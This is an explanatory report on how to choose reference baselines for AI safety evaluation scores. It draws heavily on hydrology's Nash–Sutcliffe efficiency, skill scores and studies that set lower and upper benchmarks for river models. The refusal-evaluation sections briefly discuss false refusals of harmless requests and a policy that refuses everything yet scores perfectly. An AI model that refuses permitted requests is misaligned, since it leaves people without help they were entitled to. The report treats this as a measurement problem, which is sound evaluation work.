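# Choosing reference baselines for AI safety evaluation scores

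## What does a safety score need before it can be read?

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model behaves acceptably, or whether it could help someone do serious harm. Most produce a score, such as the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses, and developers, researchers and governments use these scores to compare models. A score means little unless the reader also knows what a trivial policy, an earlier model or a person would have scored on the same test.

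In an invented example, a developer reports that its new model refused 95% of the harmful requests in a test. The developer's model from the year before scored 94%, and a keyword filter, a few lines of code that block any message containing words such as "bomb", scored 93%. A program that refuses every request would score 100%, although nobody would want to use it. The new model's score, which sounds high, is one point above the old model's, two points above the filter's and five points below that of the program that refuses everything.

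The test in this example is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) adds to this definition that a community of researchers takes up the test as a shared way to compare methods. The scoring rule matters as much as the items. In *MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out long tasks, some items originally required an answer in a "label: value" format that none of the tested models produced in full. The developers corrected the expected answers for 19 items and rescored the stored records without rerunning any model, which changed 39 of 600 results. The benchmark's default rule counts a refusal to act as a failure, but an alternative rule counts it as a success in two risk categories, where refusing is the safe thing to do.

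A judge has to label each response before anyone can compute a score. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, uses fixed checks where they are sufficient and a language model where they are not. The language model assesses whether the agent unnecessarily refused a safe request, using one of three labels: "over-refusal", "justified refusal" or "no refusal".

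A baseline is a predictor, policy, model or group of people whose score on a test is used to interpret another score on the same test. The old model, the keyword filter and the program that refuses everything are all baselines. The last is an example of a constant policy, which gives the same response to every item. Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices, which include reporting the lowest and highest possible scores, the score of random guessing and the score of humans. Hydrologists use the word "benchmark" for the baseline itself. *Do Nash values have value?* (Schaefli and Gupta, 2007) refers to "benchmark models", and *Setting the Bar* (Seibert, Vis and Pool, 2026) refers to lower and upper benchmarks. From here on, this report uses "benchmark" only in its AI sense.

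### The skill score

Weather forecasters have a standard way to combine a score and its baseline in one number. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Water Information Dictionary* gives the formula, which in the terms used above is:

**skill score = (model − baseline) / (perfect − baseline)**

All the quantities on the right are scores on the same test. The top of the fraction is what the model gained over the baseline, and the bottom is what there was to gain. The result is therefore the share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score that the model covers. It equals 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that only matches the baseline, and it is negative for a model that does worse. The invented model, with its 95%, gets these results:

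| Baseline | Baseline's score | Calculation | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 94% | (95 − 94) / (100 − 94) = 1/6 | 0.17 |
| Keyword filter | 93% | (95 − 93) / (100 − 93) = 2/7 | 0.29 |
| Refusing everything | 100% | (95 − 100) / (100 − 100) = −5/0 | undefined |

The last row has no value because refusing everything already earns a perfect score, which leaves no room for improvement and makes the calculation divide by zero. This is a flaw in the test, which contains only harmful requests, so refusing too much doesn't lower the score.

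Zero denominators also occur in real evaluations. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on AI models that control robots, scores each safety method by comparing its failures, and the physical contact it causes, with those of the unmodified robot policy. On several tasks the unmodified policy caused no such contact, and the paper leaves the score undefined rather than adding a small number to the denominator. On one task where the policy caused very little contact, 727 of the 2,000 random resamples used to estimate the uncertainty had a denominator of zero.

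The formula also works when lower scores are better. If the developer counts harmful requests answered instead of refused, the new model scores 5%, last year's model 6% and a perfect model 0%, and (5 − 6) / (0 − 6) is again 1/6. But when the baseline is close to the perfect score, small changes in the new model's score change the result a lot. On a test of 100 items, one more refusal would raise the new model's refusal rate from 95% to 96% and double its skill against last year's model to 1/3.

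In *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, Wheatcroft (2019) argues against using skill scores at all for probabilistic forecasts, partly because a perfect score is often out of reach for reasons the forecaster cannot control. Safety tests have the same problem. If 2% of the requests labelled "harmful" are really harmless, a sensible model would answer them and could score at most 98%. The new model's skill over last year's is 1/4 when measured against that ceiling, rather than 1/6 when measured against 100%.

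Wheatcroft also shows that the skill score can be biased in small samples. In his example, two forecasting systems are equally good, so the skill of one over the other should be 0. But with squared error as the measure, the expected skill score over N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2), or −0.25 for ten forecasts. Finally, he objects that the original scores can't be recovered from the skill score. A skill of 1/6 can mean a rise from 94% to 95% or from 40% to 50%. He prefers the plain difference between the two scores. For safety tests, it seems enough to report the model's score and the baseline's score next to the skill score, so readers can calculate the difference and see how much room for improvement the baseline left.

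### Refusal, honesty and dangerous capabilities

Refusal evaluations give a model a set of requests and count how many it declines. Stewart and Botter (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, describe the attribute that such tests might measure as a tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating prompts. A high score is reassuring as long as the requests are harmful. On harmless requests, a lower score is better, because each refusal is a false refusal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 60% of the benchmarks in its core set measure only unsafe behaviour, and so cannot distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything. High scores can also stop being informative when a dataset is saturated, meaning that models' scores are bunched near the top. Stewart and Botter found this in three of the four datasets in the HELM Safety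 suite that could plausibly measure harmful refusal.

Honesty evaluations test whether a model's statements are true, or whether they conflict with what the model otherwise treats as true. A well-known example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, mentions it among the attempts to measure safety. A high score is reassuring when a test reports the share of true answers, but some tests report how often a model lies or invents facts, in which case a low score is reassuring. Both kinds of score can mix honesty with knowledge, since a model that gets a date wrong may not know the right one.

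Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could do something harmful if a user wanted it to, such as break into a computer network or help design a weapon. Here a low score is reassuring, and the "perfect" score in the skill formula is the worst result. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is a better language model than GPT-2 but may still be judged worse on safety, because it can produce harmful material that GPT-2 could not. Some of these evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than a comparable group does without it. The group without the system is the baseline. Low scores deserve some suspicion because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), results depend so heavily on the test items and the prompt that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

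### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

A refusal test that includes harmless requests has four possible outcomes. Meteorologists have names for the same four outcomes in forecasting, where a forecast of rain or of no rain can be right or wrong. The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* sets them out in a two-by-two table on its website. In a refusal test, a harmful request corresponds to a rainy day and a refusal corresponds to a forecast of rain. The table below assumes the original test in the invented example had 100 harmful requests, and adds 200 harmless ones.

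| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Model refuses** | Hit: 95 | False alarm (false refusal): 30 |
| **Model answers** | Miss: 5 | Correct negative: 170 |
| **Total** | 100 | 200 |

The hit rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses:

**hit rate = hits / (hits + misses) = 95 / 100 = 0.95**

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses:

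**false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct negatives) = 30 / 200 = 0.15**

The false-alarm *ratio* has a similar name but a different denominator. It is the share of all refusals that were mistaken, here 30 / 125, or 0.24. In the WMO's own example, a made-up year of daily rain forecasts, the false-alarm rate is 0.15 and the false-alarm ratio is 0.32. The choice matters because the ratio depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests. If there were 2,000 harmless requests instead of 200 and the model behaved the same way, there would be 300 false alarms, and the ratio would rise to 0.76 while the rate stayed at 0.15.

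Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate also gives a value for the undefined row of the earlier table. A program that refuses everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, so its difference is 0. A perfect model's difference is 1, and the invented model's is 0.95 − 0.15, or 0.80. With this difference as the score, the invented model's skill against constant refusal is (0.80 − 0) / (1 − 0), or 0.80. A constant policy can still score well on some other measures that count both kinds of error. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined a benchmark on which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and found that always answering "unsafe" outranks five real models on F1, a common accuracy measure.

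### Why hydrology is a useful case

Hydrologists have argued about baselines for decades. Many of them use rainfall–runoff models, which estimate how much water will run off a catchment from the rainfall, the temperature or potential evaporation, and the characteristics of the land. A catchment is an area of land that drains to a common outlet, as the USGS's *Watersheds and Drainage Basins* explains. Peel and McMahon, in *Historical development of rainfall-runoff modeling*, count 279 such models, with uses that include forecasting floods and estimating the flow of rivers that nobody has measured. The dominant score in the field is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which equals 1 when a model is perfect and 0 when it predicts the flow only as well as the mean observed flow would. Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025), in *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, attribute its dominance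 more to tradition than to any demonstrated technical superiority. Hydrologists have also long misread it. In 2007 Schaefli and Gupta doubted that their colleagues knew what a value of 0.87 meant, and cited warnings that went back to 1989. In 2026 Seibert and colleagues reported that many studies still judge models by a fixed pass mark, whatever the catchment. Both papers propose better baselines.

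The case for applying these lessons to AI safety rests on analogy, without the support of an established field. The arithmetic transfers easily because nothing in the skill formula or the two-by-two table is specific to water or weather, and the WMO notes that its methods can easily be applied in other fields. Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Hydrologists compare a model with a measured flow, while a safety score depends on a judge's labels and on someone's view of which requests are harmful. A developer can also train a model on the same items later used to test it.

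Hydrologists also still disagree about how to score their models. Williams (2025) argued that they should replace the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency and a related score with plain measures of error, because both scores mix a model's accuracy with the variability of the river. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, replied that plain error measures have the same problem, and that the older scores at least let researchers compare models on common terms. *HydroTuring* (2026) raises the separate concern that neither of the older scores checks the physics inside a model, so a model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. This concern applies equally to language models.

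## How did hydrologists find a baseline hidden in their standard score?

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) measures how closely a model's simulated river flow matches the flow that hydrologists observed. Its formula is:

**NSE = 1 − Σ(observed flow − simulated flow)² / Σ(observed flow − mean observed flow)²**

Σ stands for a sum over all the time steps in the record, often days. The top of the fraction is the model's total squared error. The bottom is the total squared error of a much simpler predictor, which always predicts the mean observed flow. This predictor is a baseline, although a hydrologist can report an NSE of 0.87 without mentioning it.

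The NSE is a skill score. If the score on the test is the squared error, a perfect model scores 0, and the general formula becomes:

**skill score = (model's error − baseline's error) / (0 − baseline's error) = 1 − model's error / baseline's error**

This is the NSE when the baseline is the mean flow. A value of 0.87 means that the model's squared error is 87% smaller than the error from always predicting the mean. Always predicting the mean flow is a constant policy, like refusing every request, but no other constant prediction has a smaller squared error on the same record. It also relies on hindsight, because nobody knows the mean flow of a period until the period is over.

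### The same errors on two rivers

The mean is a much better predictor for some rivers than for others. In the invented example below, a model is wrong by one unit of flow in every season on two rivers with the same mean flow.

| | Snow-fed river | Steady river |
|---|---|---|
| Flow in the four seasons | 2, 2, 18, 18 | 9, 11, 9, 11 |
| Mean flow | 10 | 10 |
| Squared error of the mean | 4 × 8² = 256 | 4 × 1² = 4 |
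| Squared error of the model | 4 × 1² = 4 | 4 × 1² = 4 |
| NSE | 1 − 4/256 = 0.98 | 1 − 4/4 = 0 |

The model makes the same errors on both rivers, but its NSE is nearly perfect on the snow-fed river and 0 on the steady one. On the snow-fed river, the mean is off by eight units in every season, so almost any model that accounts for the spring melt will beat it easily. On the steady river, the mean is never off by more than one unit.

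Schaefli and Gupta point out that, as a result, a daily simulation of a strongly seasonal river can earn a high NSE by reproducing the seasonal cycle while missing all the smaller rises and falls. On a river that fluctuates around a steady level, a model has to explain those small fluctuations to score well. In *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, Ruzzante and colleagues (2026) separate the regular seasonal part of river flow from the rest and warn that a high NSE on a seasonal river can hide a poor simulation of the differences between years.

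The score also has no lower limit, which makes averages over many rivers hard to interpret. Mathevet, Michel and colleagues (2006), in *A bounded version of the Nash-Sutcliffe criterion for better model assessment*, tested three models on 313 catchments. The best model had a median NSE of 0.72 but a mean of only 0.56, because it failed badly on a few catchments, scoring as low as −8.15. They proposed using NSE / (2 − NSE) instead, which always lies between −1 and 1. This lowers an NSE of 0.87 to 0.77. But the new score is still 0 when the model does only as well as the mean flow, so it has the same baseline and the same weakness on seasonal rivers.

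### From 1970 to the calendar-day mean

The baseline was explicit when the score first appeared. Nash and Sutcliffe (1970), in *River Flow Forecasting Through Conceptual Models*, complained that hydrologists did not always present their results in a way that let others judge how efficient their models were. They proposed comparing a model's squared error with the squared error of the mean flow, which they called the "no model" value. They offered the approach tentatively, for colleagues to discuss and amend.

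They also had a second formula, for deciding whether a new part was worth adding to a model. If the efficiency is E₁ without the part and E₂ with it, the efficiency of the part is:

**(E₂ − E₁) / (1 − E₁)**

For example, if a better treatment of soil moisture raises a model's efficiency from 0.80 to 0.85, the change has an efficiency of 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25, because it removed a quarter of the remaining error. This is the general skill score with the simpler model as the baseline. Nash and Sutcliffe recommended starting with a simple model and accepting or rejecting each addition partly on this measure. Their paper therefore already included a way to compare a model with something better than the mean.

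Other hydrologists soon began using the first formula. Aitken (1973), in *Assessing Systematic Errors in Rainfall-Runoff Models*, applied it to published results for seven models on 17 catchments. In one small Australian catchment, the efficiency was below zero. The model had simulated 61 months without flow, but the river had run dry in only 36.

In 1978 Garrick, Cunnane and Nash, the last of whom co-wrote the 1970 paper, criticised the baseline. *Evaluating the use of "goodness-of-fit" measures in hydrologic and hydroclimatic model validation* (Legates and McCabe, 1999) recounts their objections: even poor models reached efficiencies of 80 or 90%, the best models did not score much higher, and comparing a model with the overall mean was "unnecessarily primitive". They proposed the calendar-day mean instead, which predicts the flow on 3 June by averaging the flows on every 3 June in the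 record. It captures the river's usual seasonal pattern, but not the effects of the weather in any particular year.

The World Meteorological Organization used this idea when it compared ten models of snowmelt runoff between 1978 and 1983. One of its scores was a "coefficient of gain from daily means", which is a skill score with the calendar-day mean as its baseline. In *Approximate confidence intervals for numerical verification criteria used in hydrological models*, Cavadias and Morin (1985) reanalysed the results and treated the calendar-day mean as an eleventh model, which they called "Peasant". On the Durance, a French river, Peasant had an average yearly NSE of 0.778 over the six years that the modellers used to fit their models, while one of the real models scored 0.724.

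The calendar-day mean's average score fell to 0.178 in the four years set aside for testing, and its score in the worst year was −1.009. The best real model averaged about 0.88. The daily averages came from the six earlier years, and the river behaved differently in some of the later ones. A baseline, like a model, can therefore look strong on the data used to build it and weak on new data, so a fair comparison gives both the same information.

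Legates and McCabe suggested replacing the squared errors in the formula with absolute errors, because squaring gives a few extreme floods too much influence. They also suggested letting the user choose the baseline, such as seasonal averages or persistence, the assumption that the next value will be the same as the last one. In an example they gave from climatology, researchers estimated air temperature at places without a weather station. The baseline, a long-term average, did better than the usual method of interpolating between stations, even though interpolation captured much of the seasonal variation.

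### Why the old baseline survived

These criticisms did not displace the mean flow as the baseline. Gupta and colleagues (2009), who proposed the Kling–Gupta efficiency as an alternative score, cited five papers from 1978 to 2007 that recommended a seasonal baseline. Yet *Nash and Sutcliffe* remains one of the most cited papers in hydrology, with more than 28,000 citations on Google Scholar according to *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026).

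Melsen and colleagues looked for social reasons why the NSE became the standard score. Computers made models easier to build, and as models and scores multiplied, hydrologists needed to settle on a few scores that everyone accepted. In 1990 a committee recommended the NSE and two other measures. A leading developer of SWAT, a popular model of river catchments, adopted the NSE but not the other two, which secured its dominance. *Criteria for Evaluation of Watershed Models* (1993), a report for practising engineers, still listed the lack of uniform criteria among their problems, so there was demand for a common score.

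In an earlier conference abstract, *Lock-ins and path dependency in evaluation metrics used for hydrological models*, Melsen, Puy and Saltelli (2024) reported that the NSE is part of the research culture of hydrology and does not appear in neighbouring fields. They described a lock-in in which scientists trust a model partly because their peers accept the way it was evaluated, which makes it harder to use a different score. This history shows that wide use is weak evidence for a score's baseline, since most users inherited the baseline along with the formula. It does not show that the NSE is a bad measure.

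### A better baseline for mountain rivers

In a 2007 commentary, Schaefli and Gupta set out to show what a better baseline would change. They began with high mountain catchments that Schaefli and three other colleagues had modelled in 2005. A first rough search in that study, using random values for seven of the model's parameters, produced NSE values above 0.9. The calendar-day mean alone reached 0.85, so those values were less impressive than they sound.

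To measure what the model added, Schaefli and Gupta replaced the mean flow in the NSE formula with the flow predicted by a baseline of the user's choice:

**benchmark efficiency = 1 − Σ(observed flow − simulated flow)² / Σ(observed flow − baseline flow)²**

This "benchmark efficiency" is a skill score, and it is called "skill" below. It can also be calculated from two NSE values on the same record, because the error of the mean flow cancels out:

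**skill = (model's NSE − baseline's NSE) / (1 − baseline's NSE)**

This is the formula that Nash and Sutcliffe used for an added model part, with the baseline in place of the simpler model.

The new comparison revealed differences between three Swiss rivers on which the model had seemed to do about equally well. The model's NSE was 0.94 on the Rhone, 0.92 on the Lonza and 0.90 on the Drance, while the calendar-day mean scored 0.83, 0.72 and 0.84. The model was therefore far ahead of its baseline on the Lonza but only slightly ahead on the Drance. Schaefli and Gupta give the skill as 0.62 for the Lonza, 0.55 for the Rhone and 0.22 for the Drance. These figures are lower than the printed NSE values imply, by more than rounding can explain, but the rivers rank in the same order either way.

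### Building a baseline from rainfall

The calendar-day mean is less useful for a river whose flow depends mainly on when it rains. Hydrologists often show a graph in which the simulated flow rises and falls with the observed flow, and treat the match as a success. Schaefli and Gupta object that most of this movement comes from the rain, which the model receives as an input. What the model should explain is how the catchment changes the rain into river flow, by storing the water, delaying it and smoothing out its peaks. They therefore built a baseline that does this in the crudest possible way:

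1. **Scale the rainfall.** Multiply each day's rainfall by the runoff ratio, which is the mean flow divided by the mean rainfall. The total volume of water now matches the river's.
2. **Delay it.** Shift the scaled rainfall later by a fixed number of days, choosing the delay that gives the smallest squared error.
3. **Smooth it.** Replace each value with a moving average over several days. One way to choose the number of days is to take the one that gives the highest correlation with the observed flow.

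Suppose 20 millimetres of rain fall in one day on a catchment with a runoff ratio of 0.4. The first step turns the rain into 8 millimetres of flow, and the second delays it by, say, two days. A four-day moving average then spreads it evenly at 2 millimetres a day.

Schaefli and Gupta tested the baseline on the Leaf River in Mississippi, which they simulated with HyMod, a simple model with five parameters. They had fitted HyMod to 1948 and also ran it for 1978. For comparison, they added the Rietholzbach, a small river in the foothills of the Swiss Alps, simulated with a different model, PREVAH.

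| River and period | Model's NSE | NSE of scaled, delayed rainfall | Skill against it | NSE of smoothed rainfall | Skill against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf River, 1948 | 0.87 | −0.90 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Leaf River, 1978 | 0.87 | −0.31 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Rietholzbach, 1987–2000 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

The model's NSE is 0.87 in all three rows. Against the smoothed rainfall, the skill works out as follows:

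- **Leaf River, 1948:** (0.87 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.33 / 0.46 = 0.72
- **Leaf River, 1978:** (0.87 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.16 / 0.29 = 0.55, which Schaefli and Gupta give as 0.56 because they had the unrounded values
- **Rietholzbach:** (0.87 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.71 / 0.84 = 0.85

By NSE alone, HyMod did as well in 1978 as in the year it was fitted to. But in 1978 the smoothed rainfall was already a good guide to the river's flow, so HyMod had less to add and removed only a little over half of the baseline's error. On the Rietholzbach, the smoothed rainfall explained very little, and nearly all of the score came from PREVAH. The same refusal rate could also reflect different amounts of skill. The invented model with a 95% refusal rate had a skill of only 0.29 against the keyword filter, but on a test where the filter refused 60% of the harmful requests, the same 95% would give a skill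 of 0.88.

Part of HyMod's drop may come from the way the baseline was built. The smoothed rainfall uses a two-day delay and a four-day average in 1948, but a one-day delay and a five-day average in 1978. Schaefli and Gupta seem to have refitted the baseline to the 1978 flows, while HyMod kept its 1948 settings. If so, the baseline had an advantage in 1978 that HyMod lacked. The comparison with the Rietholzbach also involves a different model and a much longer period, so it shows how much each model added on its own river, not which model is better.

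The table also shows that a baseline can look more realistic than the mean flow and still be easier to beat. On the Leaf River in 1948, the scaled rainfall without smoothing has an NSE of −0.90, which means that its squared error is nearly twice that of the mean. Schaefli and Gupta think it unreasonable to conclude that the mean is the better predictor, because the rainfall at least rises and falls as a river does. By squared error, though, the mean is better, so HyMod scores higher against the unsmoothed rainfall (0.93) than against the mean (its NSE of 0.87). Replacing the mean with rainfall made the test harder only when the rainfall was smoothed.

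For the three mountain rivers, Schaefli and Gupta added simulated snowmelt and ice melt to the rainfall before scaling and smoothing it. The Drance again had the lowest skill, at 0.37, but the Rhone (0.64) now scored slightly higher than the Lonza (0.62), which had scored highest against the calendar-day mean. Because this baseline uses simulated meltwater, it mainly tests how well the full model turns rain and meltwater into river flow, and is a weak test of whether the simulated melt is right.

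### What a reader should be able to grasp

Schaefli and Gupta doubted that any single baseline could suit every river, so they asked researchers to explain and justify the baseline used in each study. Their basic requirement was that every hydrologist should immediately understand how much the baseline explains in the case at hand, and therefore see how much better the model is. The calendar-day mean comes close to this, since most hydrologists know roughly how seasonal a snow-fed river is. The smoothed rainfall is a more demanding baseline for a rain-fed river, but its strength is harder to guess. It scored 0.16 on the Rietholzbach and 0.71 on the Leaf River in 1978, a difference readers could not see from the skill scores alone.

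## How hard should a baseline be to beat?

A baseline that almost every model beats cannot separate good models from poor ones, and neither can a baseline that no model beats. Some hydrologists avoid the choice by using a fixed pass mark. Vis, Lewis and van Meerveld (2018), in *The goodness-of-fit myth in hydrological modelling*, criticise authors who call a model good once its NSE is above a value such as 0.7. This would make sense if all rivers were about equally hard to simulate, but they differ widely, as in this invented example:

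| | Wet catchment | Dry catchment |
|---|---|---|
| NSE of a simple model before tuning | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| NSE of the same model after tuning | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| NSE of a new model | 0.76 | 0.46 |

With a pass mark of 0.7, the new model passes in the wet catchment and fails in the dry one, where it scores 0.46. The dry score is still the more impressive result, because the simple model falls well short of the pass mark there even after tuning, while in the wet catchment it reaches the mark without tuning.

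The score before tuning is a lower baseline, which a model should reach with little effort. The score after tuning is an upper baseline, the best that one can realistically expect. Seibert, Vis and colleagues (2018), in *Upper and lower benchmarks in hydrological modelling*, recommended comparing models with both. The two baselines also give a scale:

**scaled score = (model − lower baseline) / (upper baseline − lower baseline)**

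This is the skill score with the upper baseline in place of a perfect score. The new model gets (0.76 − 0.70) / (0.85 − 0.70), or 0.40, in the wet catchment and (0.46 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10), or 0.90, in the dry one.

### Baselines for 6,000 catchments

Seibert and colleagues (2026) calculated lower and upper baselines for more than 6,000 catchments in thirteen datasets, which cover Australia, Brazil, Chile, the United States and much of Europe. They used HBV, a model that treats snow, soil and groundwater as connected stores of water. HBV has 13 parameters, which hydrologists normally tune until the simulated flow matches the observed flow.

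For the lower baseline, they left out the tuning:

1. **Draw random parameters.** Choose 1,000 random sets of values from the ranges that earlier studies used.
2. **Run the model.** Simulate the river's flow with each set, using the catchment's own rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation.
3. **Average and score.** Average the 1,000 simulated flows day by day, and score the result against the observed flow.

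For the upper baseline, a search algorithm tuned the parameters to each catchment over 3,500 model runs. Seibert and colleagues repeated the search ten times and kept the best score. The NSE values varied widely between catchments:

| | 10% of catchments score below | Median | 10% of catchments score above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower baseline | −1.31 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Upper baseline | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

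With a pass mark of 0.7, a model with random parameters would therefore pass in more than a tenth of the catchments. In another tenth, a tuned model would fail because it scores no more than 0.43. The 2018 study had already found that an untuned model can score 0.8 or higher, especially in humid or snowy catchments.

Wet catchments are easier to model because rainfall largely determines the river's flow. In dry catchments, evaporation removes a much larger share of the water, so errors in simulating it matter more. Measurement quality also varies from place to place. Even the mean flow is not always easy to beat. In the 2018 study, the untuned model did worse than the mean in only one catchment in ten, but the −1.31 in the table means it did so more often in the larger sample.

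How hard a lower baseline is to beat also depends on how researchers build it. Averaging the simulations before scoring them gave a higher NSE than the median single simulation in 99% of catchments. Wider parameter ranges also raised scores, mainly where the baseline was weak. On a variant of the Kling–Gupta efficiency, the average over 128 test catchments rose from −0.07 with the narrowest ranges to 0.41 with the widest, while the median stayed between 0.42 and 0.52. Seibert and colleagues also tried parameters they had tuned for other catchments in the same dataset, which raised the score by about 0.05 where random parameters already did fairly well. They recommend always stating the parameter ranges and using at least 1,000 random sets, because smaller samples gave unstable results.

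The upper baseline is scored on the same years that the algorithm used for tuning, so a new model tested on other years would be at a disadvantage. A model that suits a catchment better than HBV can also exceed the upper baseline and get a scaled score above 1.

Seibert and colleagues still accept fixed pass marks for judging whether a model is fit for a particular purpose. A flood agency needs predicted flood peaks that are accurate enough to act on, however difficult the river is to model. A pass mark can be used to check for that accuracy, but not to judge how well the model performs given the river's difficulty.

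### Seventeen baselines against a national model

Any single baseline will be strong on some rivers and weak on others. Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Technical note*, therefore used 17. They tested the US National Water Model, which produces flow forecasts for about 3.4 million stretches of river, in about 4,900 catchments with flow records. The baselines fall into three groups:

- **Past flows:** for example, the long-term mean flow or the calendar-day mean.
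- **Scaled rainfall:** the rainfall multiplied by the share of it that usually reaches the river, for example month by month.
- **Very simple models:** models with one or two parameters, including the smoothed rainfall that Schaefli and Gupta proposed.

The baselines used data from 2016 to 2021, the same five years that the national model's developers had used for tuning. Gründemann and colleagues scored the model and the baselines on the other years between 1980 and 2022. Their main score was the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines errors in correlation, variability and mean, and equals 1 for a perfect simulation. In each catchment, they compared the model with the baseline that scored highest there.

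The developers had tuned the large national model directly on 1,365 catchments and transferred parameters from these to the rest. The best baseline, which takes almost no computing time, predicted daily flow better than the model in about 30% of the tuned catchments and almost 50% of the others.

A few days of extreme flow can account for much of a model's error, so some of these results could depend on which years the record happens to include. To check, Gründemann and colleagues drew whole years at random from each record, with repeats allowed, until they had an artificial record of the same length. They did this 1,000 times and took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the scores. They then compared the ranges for the model and the best baseline:

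**overlap index = length of the overlap / total length that the two ranges cover**

An index of 1 means the ranges are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. If the model's range is 0.50 to 0.70 and the baseline's is 0.60 to 0.80, the overlap is 0.10 out of a total length of 0.30, so the index is 0.33. Where the baseline was ahead, there was no overlap in about 60% of the tuned catchments and 72% of the others. Multiplying these shares by the 30% and almost 50% above shows that the baseline was clearly better in about 18% of the tuned catchments and about a third of the others.

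Some of the baselines' success comes from hindsight, because Gründemann and colleagues picked the best of the 17 by its score on the test years. A single baseline is easier to beat. They cite an evaluation in which an earlier version of the national model beat the calendar-day mean in 80% of cases. They also tested daily averages, although forecasters mostly use the model for flood peaks that rise and fall within hours. With the NSE instead of the KGE, the baselines' share of wins fell to about 21% in the tuned catchments and 37% in the others.

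### Low scores and lost comparisons

The national model scored lowest in the dry central and southwestern United States. The baselines beat it in many of these places, but also in regions where it scored higher, such as parts of the Appalachians. Among the catchments with transferred parameters, central Florida also stood out.

A model may score low on a river only because the river is hard to predict, so its lowest scores may not be where it loses to a baseline. Suppose a model scores 0.3 on a desert river, where the best baseline scores 0.1, and 0.6 on a river below a dam, where the best baseline scores 0.7. Developers know that a better prediction is possible on the river below the dam, because a simple method already makes one. If they looked only at the model's scores, they would start with the desert river instead.

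Dams may explain some of the real results. The national model includes the locations of more than 5,000 reservoirs but no rules for when they release water. Gründemann and colleagues suggest that these releases are regular enough for a simple baseline to predict. Faulty rainfall data may be another cause. The model divides the recorded rainfall between storage, evaporation and river flow, so errors in the rainfall carry through to its predictions. A baseline built from past flows doesn't use rainfall. Developers can therefore use a loss to a baseline to decide where to look, but they still have to find the cause.

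### The case against local baselines

The best baseline also varied by region. Past flows did best in the Rocky Mountains, scaled rainfall in many of the drier parts of the West, and very simple models in the East. This makes it hard to use one baseline everywhere, a problem hydrologists had raised before. *A signal-processing-based interpretation of the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency* (Duc and Sawada, 2023) reports that Legates and McCabe found that the right baseline depends on the type of river, which complicates using the NSE, and that they suggested keeping the original version.

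Legates and McCabe (2013), in *A refined index of model performance*, did not defend the mean flow without reservation, however. They wrote that it may often be an inadequate baseline. Their main concern was that a score of 0 should have a clear meaning. They were responding to a rival index that runs from −1 to 1 and, over its positive range, is only a rescaled version of their own score, which uses absolute errors:

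**rival index = (1 + Legates and McCabe's score) / 2**

A model that does no better than the baseline scores 0 on their version and 0.5 on the rival index, where it looks halfway to perfect.

Duc and Sawada argue that an NSE of 0 is meaningful even without a baseline. They treat the observed flow as a signal and the model's errors as noise. At 0, the noise is as strong as the variation in the signal, so the simulation is useless. This assumes that the errors are a constant plus random noise unrelated to the flow, which would make the simulated flow more variable than the real one. Many models instead produce flows that vary too little, and for these cases they propose a modified score. Their interpretation gives the zero point another justification but, as they point out, does not make scores from different rivers comparable.

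Local baselines complicate comparisons between studies, which is a good reason to keep a common baseline but not to use only that one. Researchers can report both the NSE, so that others can compare studies, and the skill against a stronger local baseline. This adds little work because simple baselines are quick to run.

### Would plain errors be better?

Williams wanted to replace the NSE and the KGE with plain measures of error, such as the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Both are in the same units as the flow.

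The arithmetic supports the reply by Clark and colleagues that such measures, like the NSE and the KGE, mix a model's accuracy with the variability of the river. The mean flow's RMSE is the standard deviation of the flow, a measure of how much the river varies, so:

**RMSE = standard deviation of the flow × √(1 − NSE)**

The two invented rivers from the previous section show the effect:

| | Snow-fed river | Steady river |
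|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the mean flow | 8 | 1 |
| RMSE of a model with an NSE of 0.75 | 4 | 0.5 |

A model with an RMSE of 4 on the snow-fed river removes three quarters of the squared error of predicting the mean flow. By RMSE alone, it looks four times worse than predicting the mean on the steady river. NSE can mislead in the opposite direction, since errors of one unit gave a score of 0.98 on the snow-fed river and 0 on the steady one. Readers can avoid both mistakes if they have the model's error and the error of predicting the mean.

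RMSE and NSE rank models in the same order when researchers compare them on one fixed record from a single river. This is because both measures are functions of the same sum of squared errors, as Chen notes in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between RMSE and NSE Across Evaluation Scenarios*.

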